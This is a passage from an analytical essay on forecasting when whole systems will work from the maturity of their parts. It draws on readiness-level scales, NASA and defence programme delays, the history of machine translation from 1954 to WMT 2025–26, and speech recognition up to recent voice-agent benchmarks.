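From level 6 up, the scale describes systems and subsystems instead of isolated components, so a high rating includes some integration. But the rating covers only the combination that engineers tested. A radio that has flown on one satellite keeps its level 9 when designers connect it to a computer it has never exchanged data with.

In 2006, the systems engineer Brian Sauser and his colleagues therefore proposed a separate scale for connections, called *integration readiness levels*. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009) developed it further for defence programmes and added a guide to the criteria. *Mastering Systems Integration; Readiness Levels* (Muller, 2025) reproduces the original definitions. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface between two technologies in enough detail to describe it. At level 3, the technologies are compatible and share a common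 language, but nobody has assured the quality of the integration. At level 5, there is enough control to start, manage and end the connection. In the later nine-level version, an interface reaches level 9 through successful missions.

The *system readiness level* combines the two scales. Engineers divide every rating by nine, so that the top level becomes 1. They put the technology ratings in a column and the integration ratings in a square table, with a 1 for each part's connection to itself, and multiply the table by the column. They then divide each part's result by its number of connections, including the one to itself, to get that part's score. The system's score is the average of the parts' scores.

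Take three parts that are all at level 9 and all connected to one another through interfaces at level 3. Each part's technology rating is 1 and each interface's is 3/9, or 1/3. Every part therefore scores

(1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) / 3 = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

and so does the system. A forecaster who looked only at the parts would have given it full marks.

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objects that this arithmetic is invalid. Readiness levels are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance, like finishing places in a race. Multiplying them treats level 6 as exactly two-thirds of level 9, but the definitions don't support that ratio.

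This can change which system looks closer to completion. A rival system with three parts at level 6 and every interface also at level 6 scores 0.52, slightly below the system with flight-proven parts and poor interfaces. If the technology scale is renumbered so that the old level 6 counts as 7, with the old 7 and 8 squeezed in above it, the rival scores 0.60 and comes out ahead, even though the order of the levels and the systems themselves are unchanged.

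In slides from 2010, Kujawski had already answered two defences of the method. The first was that a common score in fault analysis also multiplies ordinal ratings. Kujawski replied that the military standard for fault analysis doesn't include that score, and that other engineers had criticised the score for multiplying ordinal ratings. The second defence was based on the analytic hierarchy process, an established way of ranking options. That process relies on comparing options in pairs, which Sauser's method does not do.

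Averaging can also hide a serious weakness, even if the numbers are sound. If a system has ten fully connected parts and every rating is 9 except for one interface at level 1, the score is 0.98, although that interface could stop the whole system from working. Under the product rule for reliability, nine good parts cannot make up for a broken one. Chuniversiteit notes that many engineers give a subsystem the rating of its least mature component instead of averaging. This is legitimate with ordinal ratings, and it would give the three-part system a rating of 3 if the interfaces were included.

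There is a case for rating interfaces even if the ratings are never multiplied. In a list of lessons from using the method, Sauser reports that programmes tend to play down integration and so overestimate their maturity, and that the rating exercise starts useful discussions. Adoption has been patchy, however. An official told a National Academies meeting that the US Army had no plans to write integration levels into contracts because the Army did not understand them well enough.

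### Delays at NASA

Dubos and colleagues used data on 28 NASA programmes to test whether readiness levels predict delay. They measured slippage, the extra time a programme took, as a percentage of the original estimate. A programme planned for five years that takes seven and a half has slipped by 50%.

| Readiness level at the start | Average slippage | Worst case on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
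| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

On the fitted curve, expected slippage falls by about 43% with each extra level of readiness. In the raw averages, though, most of the improvement comes between levels 5 and 6, where the scale starts to require a prototype of a system or subsystem, and there is almost none between 6 and 7. This pattern would fit the idea that testing parts together matters most, but with about six programmes at each level, it may easily be due to chance.

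In the same data, a programme's readiness level is a poor guide to how late that programme will finish. At every level, including 4 and 5, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. This surprised the researchers, who guessed that those programmes had built generous margins into their original estimates. Their curve accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages, which are much easier to fit than the 28 separate programmes.

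To rate each programme, they started from the average of its components' levels, weighted by cost, and rounded it down. Kujawski's objection to arithmetic on ordinal ratings applies here, and the average can also hide an immature part. If a programme spends 90% of its budget on parts at level 8 and 10% on an instrument at level 3, its average is 7.5 and it counts as a 7. The researchers argue that cheap components are unlikely to delay the schedule. That seems optimistic, since a spacecraft has to wait for its last essential instrument however little it cost.

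Delays compound much the same way as failures. If each of ten instruments independently has an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 11%. In later work, Dubos and Saleh treat a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies and study how the number of instruments and the mix of their maturity levels affect delivery.

Dubos and colleagues used the slippage data to calculate schedule margins. For a programme starting at readiness level 6, the margin is 30% of the estimated duration for a 50% chance of finishing on time, and 43% for an 80% chance. These figures assume that slippage follows a bell curve, which the researchers adopted for illustration because they had too few programmes to check. Conrow's *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011) examined their claims about the distributions and the link between readiness and schedule risk.

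### Cost and delay in weapons programmes

GAO has made similar comparisons for weapons. In its 2006 review of 52 programmes, research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in those that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. The figures in its 2007 review were 32.3% and 2.6%. Only 16% of the systems in the 2007 review had fully mature technologies when development started, so the group with mature technologies was probably small.

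GAO later tested several good practices statistically, on 17 programmes in 2019 and on 21 in its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020). The table shows how much longer programmes took than planned.

| Practice | Analysis | Schedule growth with it | Schedule growth without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technologies at level 6 or above when development starts | 2019 | 21.5% | 42.8% |
| Preliminary design review before development starts | 2019 | 33.5% | 80.5% |
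| Preliminary design review before development starts | 2020 | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings released by the critical design review | 2020 | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Prototype of the whole system tested by the critical design review | 2020 | 13.3% | 43.2% |

In 2019, programmes with mature or nearly mature technologies also cost 5.4% less than planned, while the others cost 24.0% more. But in 2020 technology maturity was not among the significant results. GAO explains that too few programmes had followed many of the practices to give a significant result, but doesn't say whether technology maturity was one of these. The result for drawings was significant in 2018 and 2020 but not in 2019, which shows how much the findings depend on a few programmes. GAO also used a lenient 90% confidence level, at which one or two of the 16 comparisons (eight practices, each tested against cost and schedule)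 would look significant by chance.

The prototype result is especially relevant to forecasting from parts, because it concerns the assembled system. Two programmes from the 2019 report illustrate it. The CH-53K heavy-lift helicopter programme did not test an integrated prototype until 45 months after its critical design review, and its schedule slipped by 51 months. The Joint Precision Approach and Landing System, which guides aircraft in to land, had its prototype test 85 months late and its first operational use 72 months late. Late testing may not have caused these delays, since a programme already in trouble will also test late.

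Programmes that start with mature technologies probably do better partly because they are less ambitious. The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle took most of its subsystems from existing vehicles. It entered development in December 2014 with technologies that independent reviewers judged fully mature, and by mid-2018 its planned schedule had not changed. The F-35 fighter, a far more ambitious machine, began with some technologies at the stage of laboratory bench models, and its first operational use slipped by 62 months. Differences in contracts are a less likely explanation, because GAO found no clear relationship between contract type and results in 21 major programmes.

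The evidence also leaves out cancelled programmes. GAO's statistical tests covered only programmes that had reached production, and the NASA comparison could include only those with a final duration. A control system for GPS satellites had been in development for more than 13 years, at a cost of more than $7 billion, when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. Leaving out such failures probably makes development look more predictable than it is.

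### The rapid programmes of 2018 to 2025

The Defense Department created a fast route for prototypes and equipment it wants within five years. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. Eight of those programmes are still on the route, and seven of them still have immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter, a new version of an old aircraft, started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

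Eleven programmes began without identifying any technologies as critical. One of them, the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, identified its critical technologies only in 2026, seven years after joining the route by GAO's count, and the Army rated several as immature. Before then, a forecaster who checked the maturity of the XM30's listed critical technologies would have found no problems, because none were listed.

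Across NASA and the Defense Department, immature parts are a useful warning of delay, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Mature parts give much weaker assurance that a system will arrive on time. The Air Force's plan to put commercial engines on the B-52 bomber shows how long it can take to fit an existing kind of product into an existing machine. In 2020 the programme expected to complete its two rounds of prototyping in six years. It now expects to take 14 years from its start to deliver a first usable capability.

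## Machine translation since 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences spelled in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One came out as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM and Georgetown University had built the system, and the New York Times reported on it on its front page the next day.

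Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a purpose-built translating machine on the same schedule. The demonstration had used six rules and 250 dictionary entries, and Dostert predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

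### What the sentences hid

In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins used the makers' accounts of the program to reconstruct how it worked. The program looked up each Russian word, sometimes splitting it into a stem and an ending. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and a few code numbers. By comparing the codes of nearby words, the program could choose between two equivalents, swap the order of two words or leave a word out. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle, and the program printed "angle" for *ugla* and "coal" for *uglya*.

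The program could look words up, choose meanings and reorder words on a computer built for arithmetic, but it did so on about 60 sentences that Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin had picked. Its dictionary held only the words those sentences needed. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and nearly every verb was in the third person. Russian has no articles, so any program has trouble deciding where English needs "the" or "a", and Garvin mostly chose sentences that needed neither. A Russian case ending can call for several English prepositions, but the program had at most one for each ending.

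The codes for the verb *yavlyayetsya*, which can mean "appears" or "constitutes" among other things, were especially contrived. The program chose between these two meanings by checking the word before the verb. Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which correctly produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". With the same code, the program would also have used "appears" in a sentence saying that Vladimir is the director.

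Hutchins accepts that the program translated the chemistry sentences. Many of them follow patterns such as "X is produced from Y", and a bigger dictionary would have covered more sentences of that kind. The general sentences, which reporters preferred to quote, depended on codes written just for them. Dostert's estimate of 100 rules assumed that the next 20,000 words would behave like the first 250.

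### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT hired Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person appointed to study machine translation. He organised the 1952 conference that turned Dostert from a sceptic into an enthusiast, but by the end of the decade he had become the field's best-known critic. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short passage in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

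A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. When told that a toy box is in a pen, English readers picture a playpen without noticing the ambiguity, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both kinds of pen are. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched research in the field, thought that enough of the surrounding words would make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for an intelligent reader but not for a computer, which could process a whole book and still lack the information that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

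Colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel called the idea "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia. It would also need to reason from the facts in that encyclopedia. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts rather than storing them all, and nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same.

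Bar-Hillel conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing, and that some articles might have none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, anyone who promised translations as good as a qualified translator's would have to employ a *post-editor* to correct the machine's output. Engineers now call this kind of problem the *long tail*, meaning the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine the failure rate.

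Bar-Hillel also saw that a component can be dangerous because it is nearly always right. If a Russian word almost always has one meaning in chemistry, a chemical glossary will give that meaning every time. When the word means something else, the translation will make sense but be wrong, and the post-editor will have no reason to correct it.

The paper closes by warning that early success can make a translation program seem closer to completion than it is. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has 30,000 possible renderings (Bar-Hillel says "a few tens of thousands"), counting every combination of word meanings. A program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three possible meanings each, so 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. It has eliminated 99.7% of the renderings, but if it guesses the last four words, it will get the sentence right one time in 81. Choosing among 30,000 renderings takes about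 15 yes-or-no decisions and choosing among 81 takes a little over six, so by this measure about two-fifths of the work is left. Bar-Hillel thought the methods of the day left five or six ambiguous words rather than four.

Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a name borrowed from earlier researchers. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent to be impossible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later extended the criticism to AI in general, calling the mistake the *first-step fallacy*, which he credited to Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus compared it to climbing a hill and taking that as assurance that one will reach the sky by continuing. I find this comparison weaker than Bar-Hillel's argument, because some first steps do lead to the goal, and Bar-Hillel could name the missing component.

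### The ALPAC report

Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation. Bar-Hillel (1959) complained that talk of an incomparably better system tomorrow discouraged people from building a useful one today. The full survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), described high-quality, partly mechanised translation as commercially attainable in the near future. Oettinger (1963), another early researcher, broadly agreed with the critique and blamed "overzealous propagandists" for the original hopes.

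The American agencies that funded the research then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. In its 1966 report, ALPAC defined machine translation as producing a useful text without human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had done this for general scientific writing or would do it soon. When the Georgetown group tried to produce useful output in 1962, it had to add post-editing, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation. ALPAC also found no shortage of translators. It reprinted sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that they were more readable than the output of systems built a decade later, which translated text that nobody had selected for them.

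American funding collapsed and stayed low for more than a decade, although the committee's evidence dealt mainly with the US government's need for translations from Russian. The committee had also recommended paying for research in computational linguistics and tools to help translators.

### Weather forecasts, then everything

The Canadian government needed its weather forecasts in English and French. Researchers at the University of Montreal built METEO, which began translating them in 1977 and stayed in service until 2001. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and a clipped, repetitive grammar, so ambiguities like Bar-Hillel's rarely arise. METEO could also detect sentences it couldn't analyse, and it left those to human translators. Hutchins gives weather reports as an example of a highly restricted domain in which a system can do without post-editing.

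The same group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which are also technical and repetitive but have a far larger vocabulary and more complicated sentences. That project ended in 1981 without producing a system worth using. A forecaster who had concluded from METEO that technical translation was nearly solved would have been badly wrong.

Around 1990, researchers at IBM gave up handwritten rules and used large collections of translated text to estimate how likely one word was to translate another. In 2006, Google launched a free web service that used this statistical approach. It translated almost anything for anyone, with no reviewer. The translations were often bad, but they were good enough for a reader who wanted the gist of a foreign page. In 2016, Google began moving to end-to-end neural networks, which had no separate dictionary or reordering component for a forecaster to check.

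### The parity dispute of 2018

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores human judges gave the system and those they gave human translators. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations one sentence at a time on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best system and a set of new professional translations both averaged about 69.

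Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison with professional translators as judges. They showed some judges single sentences and others whole documents, and asked which of two translations was better. On how well the translation conveyed the original's meaning, the judges chose as follows:

| What the judges saw | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
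| Single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 52% | 11% |

Only the preference for human translations of whole documents was statistically significant. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice some errors, such as the same name being translated two different ways. On fluency, the judges preferred the human translation in both settings.

Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. Judges rated the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but there was no significant difference on the others. Toral's professional judges also agreed with one another more than the amateurs did. Microsoft's result therefore held for the test it used, but that test was easier than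 translating Chinese news.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The field's main annual competition, run by the WMT conference, now meets most of these objections. In 2025 its organisers used texts originally written in the source language, presented them as whole documents and hired professional translators to mark errors and give scores for most language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs and matched or beat the human translation in ten. The human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had one.

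| Language pair | Best machine score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

By this measure, machines have met Bar-Hillel's standard of quality "comparable to that of a qualified human translator" for several major languages. Kocmi and colleagues caution that their human translations did not go through the checks that a sworn translation or a published novel would. The judges also often disagreed. For English to Chinese, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23.

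An average score is also a poor guide to how often a translation fails badly. Even the best system for a language pair often scored below 90 on a passage. These systems did worst on speech, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The top English-to-Estonian system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech.

The high marks for fiction are surprising, since Time's *Science* column had once reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, as they had the news and speech. Counting errors may also not show whether a translation keeps the author's voice.

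Developers could much more easily show that a translation system can work unattended if software could judge its output reliably. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the leaders overall. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers had trained it on scores from similar automatic judges. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that on some tasks language models agree with human judges as well as the humans agree with one another, though both levels of agreement are often low.

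WMT (2026) made that year's task harder by adding instructions on matters such as formality, glossaries and file formats. It also encouraged its human translators to start from machine output, and planned no human translations for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with an automatic judge. Machine output edited by people came first on average, while human translation from scratch came in the middle. The ranking alone does not show whether people still improve on the best machine output or whether the automatic judge prefers translations that stay close to the original's structure.

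### Whether machines needed world knowledge

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that giving a machine that knowledge was a fantasy. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the translator Victoria Livingstone, who once received a Spanish document about "HIP's asthma program". HIP was a health insurance plan, but Google Translate had rendered the phrase as asthma of the hip. When Livingstone later gave ChatGPT the same phrase, without the rest of the brochure, it kept HIP as a name. Translating the phrase correctly takes some idea of what asthma is and who runs programmes for it, just as translating Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box takes some idea of the size of a pen.

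Language models acquired that knowledge through statistical training on enormous amounts of text, not from a universal encyclopedia written for the purpose. Bar-Hillel's survey had included a section criticising the overestimation of statistics. Someone in 1960 could have correctly identified the missing component and still had no good way to forecast when it would arrive.

Livingstone also found a case that ChatGPT handled less well. A public notice compared water pollution to rubber duckies, a familiar toy in the United States. A Mexican colleague found the literal Spanish bizarre, so the two translators had written "toys" instead. ChatGPT produced the literal version, which was grammatical but missed the point of the comparison.

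### Where people still check

Companies were publishing unreviewed translations well before the parity dispute. Microsoft began putting raw machine translations of its technical support articles online in 2003. Customers could usually tell when a badly translated instruction hadn't worked, and the alternative was often no translation at all.

European patent law accepts machine translations for some purposes but not others. The European Patent Office provides them to show people what a patent covers, but under the EU's 2012 regulation on unitary patents they have no legal effect. In a dispute, the owner may have to supply a full human translation. The regulation also requires owners to file one extra human translation during a transitional period, which began in 2023 and can last up to 12 years. The period can end earlier if experts find machine translation good enough.

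A federal rule issued in 2024 requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts in American health care, including texts for which accuracy is essential. Publishers of fiction face no such rule, and by August 2025 the British company GlobeScribe was offering to translate novels with AI for $100 each, though Livingstone expected style and nuance to suffer.

| Event | Date | What the system did |
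| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 1954 | Translated about 60 chosen sentences |
| Supervised product | Around 1960 | Translated Soviet technical documents for the US Air Force, with post-editors |
| Unattended service in a limited domain | 1977 | Translated Canadian weather forecasts, leaving difficult sentences to people |
| General replacement of people | Not by late 2026 | People still review translations in law and medicine |

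Dostert's forecast came true on time if read loosely, because the Air Force installed its first translating machine in 1959. But if "accomplished fact" meant translation that nobody had to correct, machines took 23 years to achieve it for weather forecasts. On general text, they took about 70 years to match professional translators' scores, and did so only for some languages.

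## Speech recognition and spoken assistants since 1971

In 1971, five years after the ALPAC report, the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) started a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech. The best machines of the time could recognise a few hundred words, but only if they had samples of the speaker's voice and the speaker paused after every word. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. His own advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

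### A forecast that came true

The advisers set unusually precise targets for this programme, called Speech Understanding Research. Petrick (1977) lists them in *Report of the ACL 1977 Annual Meeting Panel on Speech Understanding*. By 1976, a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers over a good microphone, with slight tuning for each speaker. It could use a highly artificial grammar and a very narrow task. It had to understand more than 90% of sentences and respond within a few times the duration of the speech, on a computer running 100 million instructions per second.

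In September 1976, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Harpy, which took spoken requests for abstracts of AI papers. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, it got 97% of words right and understood 95% of sentences, using about a tenth of the computation the programme's targets allowed. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* calls the programme a rare case in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. Reddy helped build Harpy, but these results support the claim.

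Harpy did so well largely because its makers limited what anyone could say to it. They compiled the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar into a single network in which every path was a permitted sentence. Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound, dropping all but the most promising paths along the way. At each point in a sentence, the grammar allowed fewer than ten next words on average. A rival system, HWIM, allowed about 196 and misunderstood 57% of its test sentences. When asked why Carnegie Mellon had done so much better, the 1977 panel mentioned its restrictive grammar and its faster software, which let the team test as many sentences in an hour as HWIM's builders could in a night.

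The same restrictions kept Harpy from becoming a product. The test speakers read sentences the grammar permitted, but a customer would have had to learn the grammar first. Every new task needed a new grammar and a new network. On the computers of the day, Harpy also took 10 to 30 times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it.

Accuracy also fell as conditions became more like ordinary use. In one test, Harpy got 2% of spoken digits wrong. Without tuning for each speaker, the error rate rose to 7% across 20 people, and over a telephone it reached as much as 11%. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-digit phone number right is 82% at a 2% error rate, 48% at 7% and 31% at 11%.

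Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some researchers and DARPA managers believed the programme had failed. DARPA did not fund the second five years. In 1997, 21 years after Harpy, Dragon Systems launched a general-purpose dictation program that let people speak without pausing between words. Its founders, James and Janet Baker, had worked on statistical speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA programme. Vocabularies by then exceeded 65,000 words, but Lippmann (1997) observed that commercial recognisers had succeeded in only a few constrained areas. One was quoting share prices by telephone, for which the stockbroker Charles Schwab had a system that could recognise the names of 13,000 securities.

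### What speech researchers expected

In 1997 Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield asked researchers at a leading speech-recognition workshop to give the year in which each of twelve possible events would happen, or to answer "never". He repeated the survey every six years, later with Ricard Marxer. The surveys are rare direct evidence of how experts who know the components well forecast whole applications. The table gives the combined results for the original twelve events, from *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023).

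| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

One respondent to the first survey answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. Speech recognition improved throughout the 12 years between the first survey and the third, but the median date moved 18 years later, so its applications seemed further away. By 2021, however, the researchers expected a shorter wait than in 1997.

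The median dates for individual statements moved at very different speeds:

| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by voice over the telephone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
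| Voice control is as common in cars as power windows | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat with a machine for ten minutes without realising it | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |

The share of respondents who thought booking flights by voice would never become normal rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015. Some told Moore and Marxer that websites were easier to use for this task, a reason that has little to do with speech technology. A forecaster would not have learned about this competing way to book flights from a list of component capabilities.

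The researchers greatly underestimated how soon their own methods would change. In 2003, 41% said that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical technique that dominated the field, and the median forecast for the change was 2040. By 2021 nobody said "never" and the median was 2025. They also came to expect the ten-minute chat 20 years sooner than they had in 1997.

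These surveys have obvious weaknesses. Different people answered each time, only 21 did so in 2021, and a few were probably joking. Respondents favoured round numbers, and in the first two surveys the most common answers fell about ten years ahead. The 2009 survey also found no correlation between optimism and years of experience. But the researchers don't seem to have been advertising their field, because they found the 1997 results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies took notice. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) later released them alongside the second survey.

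### Word error rate and human parity

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its *word error rate*. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard set of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, matching the professional transcribers it had hired. In early 2017 IBM reported 5.5%, but it also had people transcribe the calls more carefully and put the human rate at 5.1%. Microsoft reached 5.1% that August. Two years earlier, the median respondent to Moore's survey had expected machines to match the average transcriber in 2030. The 2021 respondents gave the same date,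 so they apparently didn't think the Switchboard results had settled the question.

An error rate of 5.1% is about one word in 20. If errors were independent, a recogniser with this rate would transcribe a 12-word request perfectly only a little over half the time. Many of the errors would be harmless, but the word error rate counts them all equally. Suppose a customer at a drive-through says, "Can I get a large Coke and no pickles on the burger?" Omitting "a" and "the" gives an error rate of 17%, though a cook could still follow the transcript. If the recogniser instead changes "no pickles" to "more pickles", the rate is only 8%, but the customer gets the wrong burger.

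Average error rates also don't show how much accuracy varies between speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large companies on interviews with Americans and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers also have trouble with names, because the surrounding words give little help in guessing an unusual surname. Switchboard involves no requests, and a recogniser can transcribe a conversation perfectly without knowing when to speak or what the other person wants.

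### How one wrong word spreads

A traditional voice assistant is a pipeline of five components, and the misheard burger order can pass through all of them:

1. **Recognition** turns the sound into text, writing "more" where the customer said "no".
2. **Interpretation** turns the text into a structured request for a large Coke and a burger with extra pickles. The restaurant offers extra pickles, so the request looks valid.
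3. **Dialogue management** decides whether to ask a question, confirm or go ahead. It has an item and a size, so it goes ahead.
4. **Action** sends the order to the kitchen and may add a charge for the pickles.
5. **Speech output** turns the reply into sound. If the assistant reads back the whole order, the customer can catch the mistake. If it gives only the total, the kitchen makes the wrong burger.

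The last four components all worked correctly on the input they received, but none of them repaired the error.

Engineers have known since the 1970s that later stages can correct many of the errors made by earlier ones. HWIM's first stage identified the correct speech sound only 53% of the time, but the correct sound was among its top seven guesses 86% of the time, so it helped to pass on several candidates instead of one. Someone who had tested only the acoustic component of SRI's system would probably have given up on the system, because the component produced about 40 false word matches for every correct one. Yet SRI's team reported that the whole system understood nearly 90% of sentences. Its vocabulary was only 320 words, and grammar and context eliminated most of the false matches.

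A misheard word is harder to correct when context doesn't help to identify it. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) describe a caller whose name the agent mishears, so the account lookup fails. The agent has to realise it should ask for a spelling, hear each letter over the noise, combine the letters with what the caller said earlier, and run the lookup again.

### Removing the pipeline

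An end-to-end model takes in sound directly, so it doesn't rely on a transcript that might be wrong. It can also use tone of voice and pauses, which a transcript leaves out. But developers need examples of the whole task to train it, and in speech translation, recordings paired with translations are much scarcer than recordings paired with transcripts.

At IWSLT, an annual speech-translation competition, the best end-to-end systems were far behind the best pipelines in 2018 but had nearly caught up by 2020. In 2021 Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues compared strong systems of both kinds on translation from English into German, Italian and Spanish, and found that the gap had closed. Human judges could not tell the two kinds apart and preferred neither. Removing the handoffs eliminated one source of error, but the end-to-end systems made enough other errors that they performed only about as well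 as the pipelines.

In early 2026, Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI that were also end-to-end models. Each agent handled 278 tasks, such as exchanging an order, changing a flight or disputing a bill, in calls from a simulated customer. A task counted as complete only if the agent had made the right changes in the company's database and told the customer what it needed to.

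| Agent | Conditions | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Text | 85% |
| Three voice agents | Clear American speech, no interruptions | 31–51% |
| Three voice agents | Varied accents, noise, interruptions | 26–38% |

The voice agents were different models from GPT-5, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of speech. Ray and colleagues note that in clear conditions, the voice agents came close to text models that don't reason before answering. Much of the gap may therefore come from time pressure. A text agent can reason for as long as it needs, but a voice agent has to answer quickly, because a caller who hears nothing for ten seconds will wonder whether the call has dropped.

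Accents reduced success the most overall, lowering it by 38% relative to clear conditions for xAI's agent but hardly affecting Google's. The agents also had trouble with turn-taking. In one three-minute call about a jigsaw puzzle, the agent interrupted the customer five times, twice failed to respond, and answered a remark that wasn't meant for it. xAI's agent completed the most tasks but also interrupted the most. OpenAI's almost always responded when it should have, but scored only 6% on ignoring sounds and remarks that didn't need a response.

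All three models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and newer ones may well do better. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on software that coordinates a voice agent, uses the same 278 tasks. *DuplexWorld* (2026) extends this kind of test to navigation and to 3,825 scored conversations.

### Ordering at the drive-through

Taking drive-through orders seems well suited to an early voice agent because the menu is short, the conversation lasts a minute or two, and mistakes do little harm. In June 2021 McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that an automated system at ten Chicago restaurants got about 85% of orders right and that staff had to help with about a fifth of them. He expected voice ordering to arrive within about five years but not in the next year or so, pointing out that a system for 14,000 American restaurants would have to handle many more accents, menus and kinds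 of weather.

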